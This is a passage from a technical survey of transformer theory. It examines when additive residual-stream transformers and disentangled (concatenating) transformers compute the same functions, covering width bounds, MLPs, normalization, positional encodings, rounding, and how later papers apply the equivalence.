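Two published constructions suggest how narrow a model can be if it may approximate the function and use other components. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) build an induction head from two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. If tokens have d coordinates, the residual stream has 2d, which hold the current token and the one before it. With one-hot tokens and S = 10, the width is 20. Positions take up no space in the stream because the model adds a penalty proportional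 to distance directly to the attention scores. The error is at most a constant divided by e^p, where p is the strength of the penalty in the first layer, and this bound does not depend on sequence length.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) treats sequences in which each token depends on the k tokens before it. A model with two heads in the first layer and one in the second needs width 6S + 3, or 63 for S = 10, however large k and T are. Construction 2 needs an extra S coordinates for each additional parent, even after trimming. The narrower model stores the last k tokens in one weighted average of their one-hot vectors, with weights proportional to powers of 3. Different contexts always give different averages, so S coordinates are enough to tell them apart. The model needs more numerical precision as k grows, and its error is of order 1/T. It also uses MLPs, layer normalization and relative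 positions. This construction therefore does not show that a narrow attention-only model can match Construction 2 exactly.

### Published lower bounds

Most lower bounds on the size of transformers come from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a short example. Alice holds k bits, and Bob holds an index and wants the bit at that index. Interleaving their inputs gives a sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens on which an induction head would output that bit at the last position.

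If a one-layer transformer could do this task, Alice and Bob could run it together. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. For each head, Alice only needs to send the weighted average over her own tokens and their total weight, and Bob can then add his share. With h heads, width m and p bits per number, the message has on the order of hmp bits. Since Alice must send at least k bits, hmp must grow at least linearly with n. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) uses a similar reduction for one-layer models on Markov chains, starting from the problem of deciding whether two sets are disjoint.

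The width needed with two layers is harder to bound. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that, for every equal split of N input bits between Alice and Bob, some two-layer transformer with width and precision of order log N computes a function that requires them to exchange at least N/2 bits. No short two-party protocol can therefore simulate all small two-layer transformers, so the one-layer argument fails.

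Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid this obstacle by using a game with more players. Each player holds a stretch of the sequence, and each layer is one round of messages. Because of the causal mask, players with earlier tokens do not remember what players with later tokens send them. They show that L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of heads, d the head size and p the precision. With one more layer, the task needs only a polylogarithmic number of parameters. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to a related task.

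None of these results settles how wide the additive simulation must be. They bound hmp or Hdp, products that include the precision p, but the theorem allows arbitrary real weights and activations. With p unlimited, these bounds don't constrain width alone. They also concern particular tasks, and applying them here would require showing that a disentangled model with the same layers and heads can perform those tasks. The multi-layer bound is also weak at practical lengths, since n^(2^(−8)) is about 1.06 for two layers and a million tokens.

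The upper bounds in this literature do not apply to the theorem's additive model either. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the induction heads task with a constant number of heads, constant width and O(log n) bits if the alphabet has at most n symbols. But their definition allows arbitrary embedding and output functions, so a single number can encode a token. The theorem's additive model has a linear output matrix, so it needs at least S dimensions to output S one-hot vectors.

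### Narrow streams in trained models

Nichani and colleagues trained an additive model of width 30 on fixed random embeddings. The model is narrower than any of the exact simulations in the table for 10 tokens and 20 positions, but its first-layer attention pattern, averaged over 1,024 sequences, still came close to the dependency graph.

This is not an exact simulation of Construction 1. An average over sequences can hide differences between them, and this one covers only the first layer. The MLP between the attention layers can also compute functions that an attention-only model cannot. On a random graph, positions without a parent seem to attend to the first token, whereas in Construction 1 they attend equally to every visible position.

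A width of 30 also rules out an exact translation, at least when each token depends on the one before it. A sum of one token embedding and one position embedding can take 200 values, which span 29 of the 30 dimensions. This leaves the first head only one free dimension for the token it retrieves, so its output must overlap with the input. An attention-only model whose translation has the matrices of Construction 1 needs width 49. It is an open question whether a model of width 30 could compute the same function exactly in some other way, but the experiment shows that training can find the dependency graph in a narrow stream.

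Large trained models have even less room relative to what they compute. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream must carry their outputs to just as many neurons in later layers. With the usual head size, the attention heads in one layer can also write to as many dimensions as the stream has, so 25 layers of heads could fill it 25 times over. Such a model cannot give every output its own subspace. It can store outputs in nearly orthogonal directions, which saves width but introduces some error, or it can free space that later layers no longer need.

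The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspect of freeing space attend mainly to the current token, and their combined value and output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so they may subtract what is already there. In principle, an additive simulation could save width this way too. For example, nothing reads the T position coordinates after the first layer of Construction 1. But except at the first position, a softmax head with finite scores cannot attend only to its own position, so it would leave a small residue. The subtraction would also need an extra head, and the theorem fixes the number of heads.

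Part of the shortage comes from the convention that every layer operates on the full width of the stream, so widening the stream adds computation to every layer. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) uses a stream with D coordinates but has each attention or feed-forward module work with only d ≤ D. One map reduces the stream to d coordinates for the module, and another writes the result back. The trimmed version of Construction 1 would suit this design, since its stream has 50 coordinates but its second head reads only 20 of them to compute its scores and copies 10.

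## Extending the equivalence to MLPs, normalization and other position encodings

Theorem 3 of Nichani et al. covers attention-only transformers without normalization, with one-hot absolute positions and a fixed sequence length. Most working language models also contain MLPs, normalize the residual stream and often encode distances between tokens instead of absolute positions. Each of these features affects the two directions of the equivalence differently.

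### MLPs

An MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation function) to every coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix:

f(x) = σ(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2

An additive transformer then replaces x with x + f(x), and a concatenating one replaces it with [x, f(x)].

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that layers that append their output have the same expressive power as layers that add it, for MLPs as well as for attention. They use this equivalence to build a five-layer transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions step by step, since the construction is easier to describe if each layer appends new variables. After the first attention layer, for example, each position holds its token, its position, the constant 1, the fraction of tokens so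 far that are equals signs, and the position of the latest equals sign.

To make addition act as concatenation, they take a layer g of twice the width with g(x, 0) = (0, f(x)), so that

(x, 0) + g(x, 0) = (x, f(x))

The paper does not give the weights of g, but they are simple for an MLP. Padding W_1 with zeros below makes the layer ignore the second half of its input, and padding W_2 and b_2 with zeros on the left sends the output to that half. The hidden neurons' pre-activations are unchanged, so the construction is exact for any activation function.

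For the reverse direction, Feng and colleagues say only that a linear projection turns concatenation into addition. The projection needs no layer of its own, because whatever reads the stream next begins by multiplying it by a matrix. In the notation of the earlier proof, suppose that h = h̃Zᵀ before the MLP. The concatenating model uses ZᵀW_1 in place of W_1, so it computes the same f(h), and appends it. The new read-out matrix is [Z, I], because

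[h̃, f(h)] [Z, I]ᵀ = h + f(h)

An MLP's output needs its own block, unlike the output of a value matrix. A value matrix is linear, so a later layer can apply it to a stored average, but an activation function does not commute with averaging. For example, if two positions hold 2 and −2, an MLP that applies ReLU gives 2 and 0, and a later head that weights the positions equally should gather (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If the model had stored only the inputs, the head would gather (2 − 2)/2 = 0, and applying ReLU afterward would still give 0. The model therefore has to apply ReLU before the head averages. Only W_2, which comes after the activation function, can be applied later, but the model would then have to store all the hidden neurons, which usually takes more dimensions than storing the output.

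The MLP widens the concatenated stream. In the concatenating counterpart of Nichani and colleagues' standard transformer, the stream grows from 30 coordinates to 60 after the first head, 90 after the MLP and 180 after the second head. Without the MLP, the final width would be 120.

The arithmetic model has five heads and an MLP in each layer. If it kept every output, each layer would multiply the width by up to 6 · 2 = 12, so five layers would multiply it by up to 12⁵ = 248,832. This factor does not depend on the length of the expression, and the theorem of Feng and colleagues requires nothing more. They avoid most of the growth by keeping only the outputs that later layers use.

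### Residual connections with a learned matrix

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, study transformers that multiply the old stream by a learned matrix C before adding to it:

u = xC + attention(x)

new stream = u + f(u)

They state that an ordinary transformer, in which C is the identity, can compute the same functions with at most twice the width, four times the depth and no additional heads. Their proof replaces each layer with four. The first widens x to (x, 0). The second uses its MLP to turn this into (x, xC), which is possible because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The third performs the original attention and MLP, reading x from the first half and adding its results to the second. The fourth discards x and keeps the result.

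The first step of the proof has a gap because it refers to a lemma that widens the stream with a residual matrix (I, 0), which an ordinary transformer does not have. The stated bounds still hold if the embedding supplies the zeros from the start, which frees one layer. If z is the result, the model then has (x, z) and two layers left to turn it into (z, 0) for the next round. One layer adds z − x to the first half, and then the other subtracts z from the second half. Each needs two hidden neurons per original coordinate, which the doubled width allows.

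The costs differ from those of the concatenation argument because the learned matrix changes what is already in the stream. An additive layer can only add, so it has to compute xC separately and then remove x. Concatenation leaves x alone and lets later layers apply C when they read it. In an attention-only model, the read-out matrix simply becomes

Z^(ℓ) = [CᵀZ^(ℓ−1), V_1 Z^(ℓ−1), …, V_m Z^(ℓ−1)]

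and translating the result back into an ordinary additive model adds no layers. However, the width then grows to d_L, exponentially in depth, while Yu and colleagues reuse the same two halves at every layer.

Another reason for the fourfold depth is that the MLPs in their definition have hidden layers only as wide as the stream. If hidden layers are instead four times as wide as the stream, as is usual, one layer is enough to simulate each original layer, and only the width doubles. When the original stream has n coordinates, the doubled model has 8n hidden neurons per layer. The attention heads first write their output a to the empty half of the stream, giving (x, a). The MLP then needs 4n neurons to compute the original f, 2n to add xC − x + a to the first half, and 2n to clear the second.

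The same trick lets an MLP erase parts of the stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for hand-written transformer weights, gives an MLP f′ that subtracts its own input, so that x + f′(x) = f(x) for any chosen f. The recipe uses ReLU, but it also works with GELU because GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t. This identity holds because GELU(t) is t times the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and the probabilities for t and −t sum to 1.

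An MLP can therefore clear the position coordinates of Construction 1 after the first layer without leaving the residue that an attention head would. The second head can then write its output to those coordinates. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, this reduces the width from 50 to 40.

### Normalization and reserved coordinates

Modern models normalize the stream before each attention or MLP block, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. This placement is called Pre-Norm. The stream itself stays as it was, and only the copy that the block reads is rescaled. RMSNorm divides a vector x of n coordinates by the root of its mean square:

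N_n(x) = x / √(|x|²/n + ε)

Here |x| is the length of the vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned gain then multiplies each coordinate, but the matrices that follow can absorb it.

In the additive simulation of a concatenating model, the stream ends in zeros. These do not change |x|², but they do change the number of coordinates it is divided by. If the additive stream has D coordinates and ε shrinks by the factor n/D, then

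N_D([x, 0]) = √(D/n) · [N_n(x), 0]

The factor √(D/n) is the same for every input and position, so the weights can absorb it. The additive model divides the layer's value matrices by √(D/n) and its query matrices by D/n, because the factor appears twice in each score. In the c a b a example, D = 28, so the factor is 2 in the first layer, where n = 7, and √2 in the second, where n = 14. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so this half of the equivalence holds for RMSNorm.

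If ε must have the same value in every layer, the match is no longer exact. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the error in the example's first layer is about 0.005%.

The narrower simulations in the previous section are more likely to fail with normalization. Without it, the directions for different blocks only have to be linearly independent. With RMSNorm, the length of the additive stream must also be the same constant multiple of the concatenated stream's length for every vector that occurs. Orthogonal directions of equal length guarantee this, but overlapping directions and omitted coordinates generally do not.

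### LayerNorm and the mean

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes RMSNorm as LayerNorm without this step. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes the subtraction geometrically, as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). After rescaling, LayerNorm applies a learned gain and shift. The original definition did not include the constant ε, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that all implementations known to its authors do.

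Zero-padding lowers the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. At the start of the c a b a example, each vector has seven coordinates that sum to 2, so its mean is 2/7. After padding to 28 coordinates, the mean is 1/14. LayerNorm subtracts this mean from every coordinate, so the heads read −1/14 (times the scale factor) in the reserved coordinates instead of zero. A matrix can correct this by taking the first seven coordinates and subtracting their own mean.

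However, no matrix can correct the scale, because the scale factor varies by position. Before the second layer, padding from 14 to 28 coordinates reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 1.29 at position 3 and 1.20 at position 4. The factors differ because position 3 has stored a one-hot token and position, while position 4 has stored averages, which are shorter vectors.

One known fix is to store every value together with its negative. *Transformers on Markov Data* does this by doubling the width so that the stream holds (x, −x). The mean is then always zero, so LayerNorm only divides by a constant multiple of the norm of x. Padding again changes only a constant factor.

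To maintain the negative copy −x, the paper places two copies of each value matrix on the diagonal of a larger matrix. This works because value matrices are linear, so negating the input negates the output. The paper does the same for the MLPs, but this works only if f(−x) = −f(x), which is generally false for ReLU MLPs. An MLP that reads only x and writes both f(x) and −f(x) works for any activation function.

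Doubling the number of coordinates is convenient, but adding one would be enough. In D + 1 dimensions, the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) has D dimensions, so it can hold a rotated copy of the whole concatenated stream with all lengths preserved. The c a b a model would then need 29 coordinates instead of 56, but they would no longer correspond to individual tokens and positions.

Both versions divide by the length of x, whereas LayerNorm in a concatenating model first subtracts the mean of x and then divides by the length of the result. Both therefore let an additive model with LayerNorm simulate a concatenating model with RMSNorm, but they cover a concatenating model with LayerNorm only if its stream already has mean zero.

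### Normalizing a sum

In the other direction, the concatenating model has to reproduce the length of the additive stream, which is the length of a sum. Suppose that the stream holds (1, 0) and a head contributes one of three vectors:

| Head's contribution | Length of the sum | Length of the concatenation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | √2 |
| (0, 1) | √2 | √2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | √2 |

The concatenation has the same length in all three cases, so dividing by that length cannot give the right result. The concatenating model must apply the read-out matrix before normalizing.

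For RMSNorm, let r_j be the number by which the additive model divides at position j, so that

r_j² = |h̃_j Zᵀ|²/d + ε

If the concatenating model divides h̃_j by r_j before computing scores and averages, the earlier proof applies. The scores agree because

(h̃_i/r_i) Ã (h̃_j/r_j)ᵀ = (h_i/r_i) QKᵀ (h_j/r_j)ᵀ

Each head appends an average of the vectors h̃_j/r_j, and multiplying that average by VZ gives the additive head's output. A layer can still postpone applying its value matrix, because normalization only divides each source vector by a single number r_j. But the model must compute each r_j before it averages, so every layer needs its read-out matrix as well as its score matrices.

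As shown above, a disentangled transformer that normalizes its own concatenated stream has an additive counterpart. In the other direction, an additive transformer with Pre-Norm translates into a disentangled transformer with a different architecture, which normalizes after a linear read of the stream. The proof therefore does not establish an equivalence between one class of normalized disentangled transformers and one class of normalized additive transformers.

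Yang and colleagues describe a modification for another purpose that would also close this gap for RMSNorm. In their hand-written models, a layer sometimes needs to normalize only a few coordinates, but Pre-Norm rescales them by a factor that depends on everything else in the stream. They insert a matrix before the normalization to mask out the other coordinates. If both kinds of model have such a matrix, the translations only have to change that matrix. The concatenating model multiplies it by Z, and the additive model pads it with zeros.

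### Interference between blocks

Even where the simulation is exact, normalization weakens the separation that motivates the disentangled architecture. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that under Pre-Norm a head cannot read one part of the stream independently of the rest. If the stream is x_pos + x_type, and a matrix picks out the position, the head receives

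x_pos / |x_pos + x_type|

The denominator depends on the token type. They prove that heads can read separate subspaces without such interference only if the subspaces are orthogonal and the vectors in each have constant length.

The blocks of a disentangled stream are orthogonal, but their lengths vary. One-hot vectors all have length 1, while averages of different one-hot vectors are shorter. In the c a b a example, suppose the gain in the first layer leaves the inputs unchanged, which is possible because they all have length √2. After that layer, the stream vector has squared length 4 at position 3 and 2.625 at position 4. Position 4 stores a with weight 1/2, so without normalization its score in the second layer is half that of the full match at position 3. RMSNorm raises this to 62% because the vector at position 4 is shorter. Position 3 still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

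It is uncertain how much such interference matters in trained models. Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on numerical addition and found that, under Pre-Norm, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. When they added 11% artificial noise to the lengths of the queries and keys, 1% of the heads' sharply focused attention patterns switched to a different token. In two variants of the model, 7.5% and 5.5% noise had the same effect. Adding 1% noise to queries, keys and values in all layers reduced accuracy by around 10%, mostly through heads that spread their attention. These experiments measure sensitivity to simulated noise, and Menary and colleagues say that they have not observed the interference directly.

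They compare Pre-Norm with QKV-Norm, which normalizes each head's query, key and value vectors after the head has computed them. QKV-Norm suits the equivalence better because the vectors being normalized are already the same in both models. An additive head normalizes hQ, and a concatenating head with query matrix ZᵀQ normalizes the same vector. Padding with zeros does not change that vector either. The blocks again only need to be linearly independent. However, the model needs separate query and key matrices, since the lengths of the query and key vectors depend on more than the product QKᵀ.

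QKV-Norm did not produce better models in these experiments. On problems like those in training, its per-token accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 91.4% for Pre-Norm. On more complex problems, it was 46.8%, compared with 66.7% for Pre-Norm.

### Relative positions

Many transformers add a term to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two positions. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* uses such a term in its version of the disentangled transformer. The score there is

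h̃_i Ã h̃_jᵀ + h̃_i · r̃_(i−j)

where the model looks up the vector r̃_(i−j) in a learned table with one row per distance. The second part lets a position's contents determine which distances it favors.

Both translations preserve this form. If an additive model has the term h_i · r_(i−j), substituting h_i = h̃_i Zᵀ gives r̃_(i−j) = Zᵀr_(i−j), so the translation converts each row of the table once and leaves the scores unchanged. The reverse translation pads each row with zeros to form the additive model's table. A penalty that depends only on distance needs no change.

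Some models also add a distance vector to the values, so a head averages ρ_(i−j) as well as the stream. If the stream contains no positions, a concatenating model cannot recover the average of ρ_(i−j) later. The head can instead append its attention weight on each distance, as in the extra coordinates of the Mirror Descent paper, and the table of vectors ρ becomes another block of the read-out matrix.

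### Rotary encodings

Rotary encodings put the distance inside the product of query and key. The model splits each query and key vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance, Θ_(i−j), and the score becomes

h_i Q Θ_(i−j) Kᵀ h_jᵀ

Since Θ sits between Q and K, the model can no longer merge them into one matrix. A disentangled transformer would need a separate score matrix for every distance:

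Ã_(i−j) = Zᵀ Q Θ_(i−j) Kᵀ Z

A small example shows why one matrix is not enough. Let the query and key vectors both be (1, 0) for token a and (−1, 0) for token b, and let the rotation be 90 degrees per position. Two a's then have a score of 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 2, while an a and a b have the opposite scores. Even with one-hot positions, a single score matrix can only sum a term for the two tokens, a term for the two positions, and terms for each token with the other token's position. It therefore cannot make the effect of a pair of tokens change with their distance.

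The simplest remedy is to keep the query and key matrices separate. The concatenating model uses ZᵀQ and ZᵀK, which give the same query and key vectors as the additive model, and applies the same rotations to those vectors. In the reverse direction, the additive model pads the concatenating model's two matrices with zeros. The equivalence then holds in both directions, but the disentangled transformer must have factored scores. The earlier shortcut of putting Ã in the query matrix and an identity in the key matrix does not work here, because the rotation acts on the individual vectors and not on their product.

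### Sequence length

The fixed length T in the theorem acts as a maximum length. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a transformer with a causal mask, the first n rows of every layer depend only on the first n tokens, so two models that agree on all sequences of length T also agree on shorter ones.

The maximum sequence length comes from the one-hot positions, since a stream with T position coordinates has no coordinate for position T + 1. If the additive model has a rule that assigns a position vector p(t) to every t, the concatenating model can start from [onehot(s_t), p(t)] instead. Its first read-out matrix is then [E, I], its initial width is S + d, and the induction applies to sequences of any length. In the arithmetic model of Feng and colleagues, for instance, the position vector is a single coordinate containing t. If the model uses only relative positions, the stream can start from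 the token alone. A table with one row per distance still limits the length, but a penalty proportional to distance does not.

### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers round after most operations, so the order of operations can affect the result.

Rounding error barely affects the simulation with reserved coordinates, because it only adds zeros and multiplies by 0 or 1, which are exact operations in floating point. Without normalization, it gives the same numbers as the concatenating model if the computer adds the remaining terms in the same order. Normalization introduces factors such as √2, which cause small differences.

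Translating an additive model into a concatenating one is more sensitive to rounding, because it replaces sums in the stream with sums inside matrix products. In 16-bit floating point with an 11-bit significand, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. If one head writes 2,048 to a coordinate, a second adds 1 and a third subtracts 2,048, the additive stream ends at 0. A concatenating model stores the three numbers separately and gets 1 if it adds them with enough precision. Later layers can multiply this difference by large weights, so it is not always negligible.

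A model can even use rounding to compute. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, note that fixed-point addition is not associative, which allows nonlinear computation in parts of a transformer that are linear in exact arithmetic. The equivalence proof moves matrices through those parts, so the theorem would need a new proof for models whose definition includes rounding.

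Their results also suggest that precision affects expressive power more than extra width, at least for transformers that receive polynomially many blank symbols after the input. With constant depth and a constant number of bits per value, such models decide the same problems as circuits in AC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, they match the larger class TC⁰, whose circuits can also test whether more than a given number of inputs are on. A wider stream does not change the class as long as each position has enough bits in total to tell the positions apart. For a fixed number of layers and heads, d_L grows only linearly with T, which is well within the widths their result covers.

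Rounding can also turn soft attention into hard attention. As Yang and colleagues explain, if the highest score leads by enough, the other weights round to zero, and softmax averages only over the positions tied for the highest score. A lead of 20 gives a competing position a relative weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to zero if the model stores attention weights in 16-bit floating point, so a head can select one position exactly.

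For many applications, the predicted token matters more than the exact scores. Feng and colleagues show that their arithmetic model still chooses the right token despite a constant error in its final output, so a number of bits logarithmic in the input length is enough. A translated model's scores can likewise differ from the original's in their last digits without changing the predictions, provided the highest score leads by more than the accumulated error.

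## How later theory papers use the equivalence

The equivalence theorem is about which functions the two architectures can compute, but the papers that cite it usually study something else, such as how a model learns a task, how many layers the task needs, or what a trained model does internally. Whether the theorem supports a paper's argument depends on which half of the equivalence the argument uses and whether the paper restricts weights that the theorem leaves free.

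### The training proof of Nichani and colleagues

Nichani and colleagues were the first to rely on the theorem. They write that "given this equivalence" they study the disentangled transformer for the rest of their paper. They train every weight in their experiments, but their proof about training uses a much smaller model. In that model, they train only one block of each score matrix, A₁ (T by T) and A₂ (S by S), and fix all other weights.

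Their Lemma 1 writes this reduced model in one line. Let Y be the T by S matrix whose rows are the one-hot tokens, and let y be the one-hot vector of the last token. The output at the last position is

Yᵀ softmax(softmax(mask(A₁)) Y A₂ᵀ y)

The inner softmax gives the first head's attention pattern, which depends only on positions. Multiplying it by Y gives the tokens that the first head stores, and A₂ compares them with the last token. The outer softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and Yᵀ averages the tokens of the sequence with those weights.

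Gradient descent trains A₁ first, while A₂ stays at a small multiple of the identity, and then trains A₂. Nichani and colleagues prove that, for long enough sequences in which each position has at most one parent, the loss ends close to its minimum. Each position with a parent then places at least 1 − O(1/T) of its attention on that parent.

The equivalence theorem does not cover the restriction to two blocks. The reduced model outputs a weighted average of the tokens in the sequence, so a token that has not occurred always gets 0. Nichani and colleagues add a small constant to the predictions because the loss would otherwise be infinite. An additive transformer, even with all its value matrices set to zero, can output b whenever the current token is a, whether or not b has occurred. Many additive models therefore have no reduced counterpart, although every reduced model has an additive one.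 The choice of blocks is based on an experiment in which Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights and the entries outside these two blocks stayed small.

They also measured how well the fully trained models recover the dependency graph, using 20 random graphs on 20 positions and a three-token vocabulary. Each position had no parent with probability 1/2, and otherwise a parent drawn uniformly from the earlier positions. The first layer's attention to the true parent, averaged over the positions that have one, had a mean of 0.837 and a standard deviation of 0.054 across the graphs. Uniform attention would average about 0.14 on such graphs.

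This measurement needs no input sequences, because it applies the mask and softmax directly to the position block of the first score matrix. It leaves out the other three blocks, so it is accurate only to the extent that they are small. For their standard transformer, Nichani and colleagues instead averaged attention patterns over a batch of sequences. They could have computed the same block as PᵀQKᵀP, where P holds the position embeddings. The model's MLP would not have affected this computation, because it comes after the first attention layer.

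### Five later architectures

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 work with disentangled transformers and justify the choice in similar words, but their architectures differ:

| Paper | Architecture | Claim of equivalence | Departures from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Induction Heads* | One-hot tokens and absolute positions, causal softmax, one score matrix per head, free output matrix | "equivalent to standard transformers using only attention layers" | A softmax temperature, which the score matrices can absorb |
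| *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* | One-hot tokens, causal softmax, one score matrix per head, free output matrix | The same words | Relative positions, in both scores and values |
| Varre and colleagues | Two layers, orthogonal token embeddings, first-layer scores that depend only on positions | "retains the same representational power as the standard formulation" | Second layer has a fixed value matrix and no residual connection; output matrix tied to the token embeddings |
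| *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* | Input [I, A] for a graph with n nodes, one head per layer, width 2^(ℓ+1)·n after layer ℓ | "a reasonable proxy for its standard counterpart" | ReLU instead of softmax, no causal mask, output matrix fixed at [I, …, I] |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | Two layers with one head each, causal softmax, one score matrix per layer, free output matrix | "equivalent to a very large residual stream dimension, where all activations become almost orthogonal" | Inputs are real vectors; one of the proofs also stops positions from attending to themselves |

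Several of these papers point out that their models have no value or output projections, but the theorem's disentangled transformer has none either. Varre and colleagues cite the theorem for their general definition, which includes value matrices that later matrices can absorb. They then prove their results for the simplified model in the table.

Most of the other departures also preserve the equivalence. The proof requires only that the model compute the attention pattern from the scores and multiply the stream by it from the left. The equivalence therefore still holds if both models use the same different mask, or if both replace softmax with ReLU. Inputs can also be real-valued, because the additive model can start from a linear map of them. Relative positions are allowed if the additive model has them too.

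Fixed weights are a more serious departure. In the graph model, for example, let R be the first head's attention pattern, which has no negative entries because of the ReLU. After one layer the stream is [I, A, R, RA], and the fixed output matrix adds up the four blocks:

I + A + R + RA

For any score matrix, each entry of the output is at least as large as the corresponding entry of I + A. An additive model can output zero everywhere, so not every additive model has a counterpart in this class.

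*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also describes the disentangled transformer as "just as expressive" as the standard one and credits it to Friedman and colleagues. But Nichani and colleagues proved the equivalence, and their proof does not cover Friedman's models.

### Constructions

The second half of the theorem turns any construction in a disentangled model into one in an additive model of width d_L.

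*Selective Induction Heads* contains a construction of this kind. In its task, each token depends on the token k places earlier. The transition probabilities are the same in all sequences, but the lag k varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it. The first layer's score for an earlier position is the logarithm of the transition probability from the token there to the current one, plus a large number λ if the distance is one of the possible lags, or minus λ otherwise. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so the attention weights at the possible lags are proportional to the transition probabilities. If the possible lags are 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the weights approach 3/4 and 1/4 as λ grows.

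The second layer averages these weights over the sequence. The third layer attends mostly to the position whose lag has the highest average, and the output matrix converts the token there into a prediction. With K consecutive possible lags, the second layer has K heads. If the other two layers have one head each, the theorem's additive model has width

(S + T)·2·(K + 1)·2

For 10 tokens, 20 positions and three lags, this is 480.

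In the mirror descent paper, each token depends on one of the previous m tokens, chosen at random with probabilities that differ between sequences. The model has to estimate these probabilities. Mirror descent is an optimization method, and the version used here multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales them to sum to 1. One step from equal probabilities is therefore a softmax, which an attention head can compute. The first layer obtains its weights as in *Selective Induction Heads*, but the rest is simpler because relative positions always put the weight for lag g in the gth extra coordinate, where a single head can average it. With absolute positions, the weight for a given lag is in a different coordinate at every position, so a plain average over positions mixes the lags.

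With 10 tokens, m = 3 and three extra coordinates per head, this construction has a final width of 101. The corresponding additive model has the same width, but it must also have relative positions in both its scores and its values. A model with only absolute positions would need a different construction.

The choice of attention function also matters. The graph connectivity paper calls a model perfect on a graph if its output is positive exactly for the pairs of nodes that a path connects. The paper's L-layer construction uses identity score matrices and reaches 3^L steps. It gives an additive model with ReLU attention but not one with softmax attention, because softmax gives every position some weight, which would make the output positive for unconnected pairs too.

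The width that the theorem gives can also be far more than a task needs. For three layers and 64 nodes, it is 1,024. But an additive ReLU model of width 64 can start from the adjacency matrix A, use identity matrices for everything, and compute

h^(ℓ) = h^(ℓ−1) + h^(ℓ−1)(h^(ℓ−1))ᵀh^(ℓ−1)/n

After one layer the stream is A + A³/n, and after three layers it is a sum of powers of A up to A²⁷ with no negative coefficients. An entry of this sum is positive exactly when its two nodes are at most 27 steps apart, so this model succeeds on the same graphs with a sixteenth of the width.

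Transferring the paper's construction requires the second half of the theorem, which has a width condition. The paper cites only the first half, which is what transferring an impossibility result would need.

### Impossibility results

An impossibility proof for disentangled transformers also applies to additive ones only if it covers all possible weights, because otherwise an additive model may translate into a disentangled one that the proof doesn't cover.

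The graph connectivity paper proves an upper limit that matches its construction. For large enough n and any choice of weights, the L-layer model fails on some graph with two connected nodes 3^L + 1 steps apart. But the proof assumes that no score matrix has a negative entry, and the output matrix is fixed by definition. An additive model generally translates into score matrices with entries of both signs and a different output matrix. The result therefore does not show that an L-layer additive transformer must fail beyond 3^L steps, even if it uses ReLU attention.

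Experiments suggest that the limit may hold more widely. When weights were allowed to be negative, trained disentangled models with two layers were at least 99% accurate only for nodes up to 9 steps apart, and those with three layers only up to 27. A two-layer standard transformer had the same limit of 9. However, better weights may exist that the optimizer did not find.

The same caution applies to *Selective Induction Heads*, which reports, based on experiments, that two-layer attention-only transformers cannot solve its task. The theorem would extend a proof about all two-layer disentangled models to additive ones, but a failure in training does not prove that no such model can solve the task.

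### Results about gradients

Some facts about gradients transfer between the two architectures, even though equal expressive power does not mean that they train the same way. Varre and colleagues study why the loss often stays level for a long time before it drops again. For each k up to the n that the task requires, they construct weights that make their simplified model predict from only the last k − 1 tokens. The gradient at these weights tends to zero as the sequences get longer and the weights grow, so training can slow down there.

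If an additive model translates into a disentangled one whose gradient is exactly zero for every weight, then the additive model's gradient is zero too. This follows from the chain rule, because the two models have the same loss and the disentangled weights are smooth functions of the additive ones. But Varre and colleagues compute the gradient only for the weights that their simplified model trains. Transferring their result to additive models would require showing that the gradient also vanishes for the weights they fix, and quickly enough to offset the growth of the trained weights.

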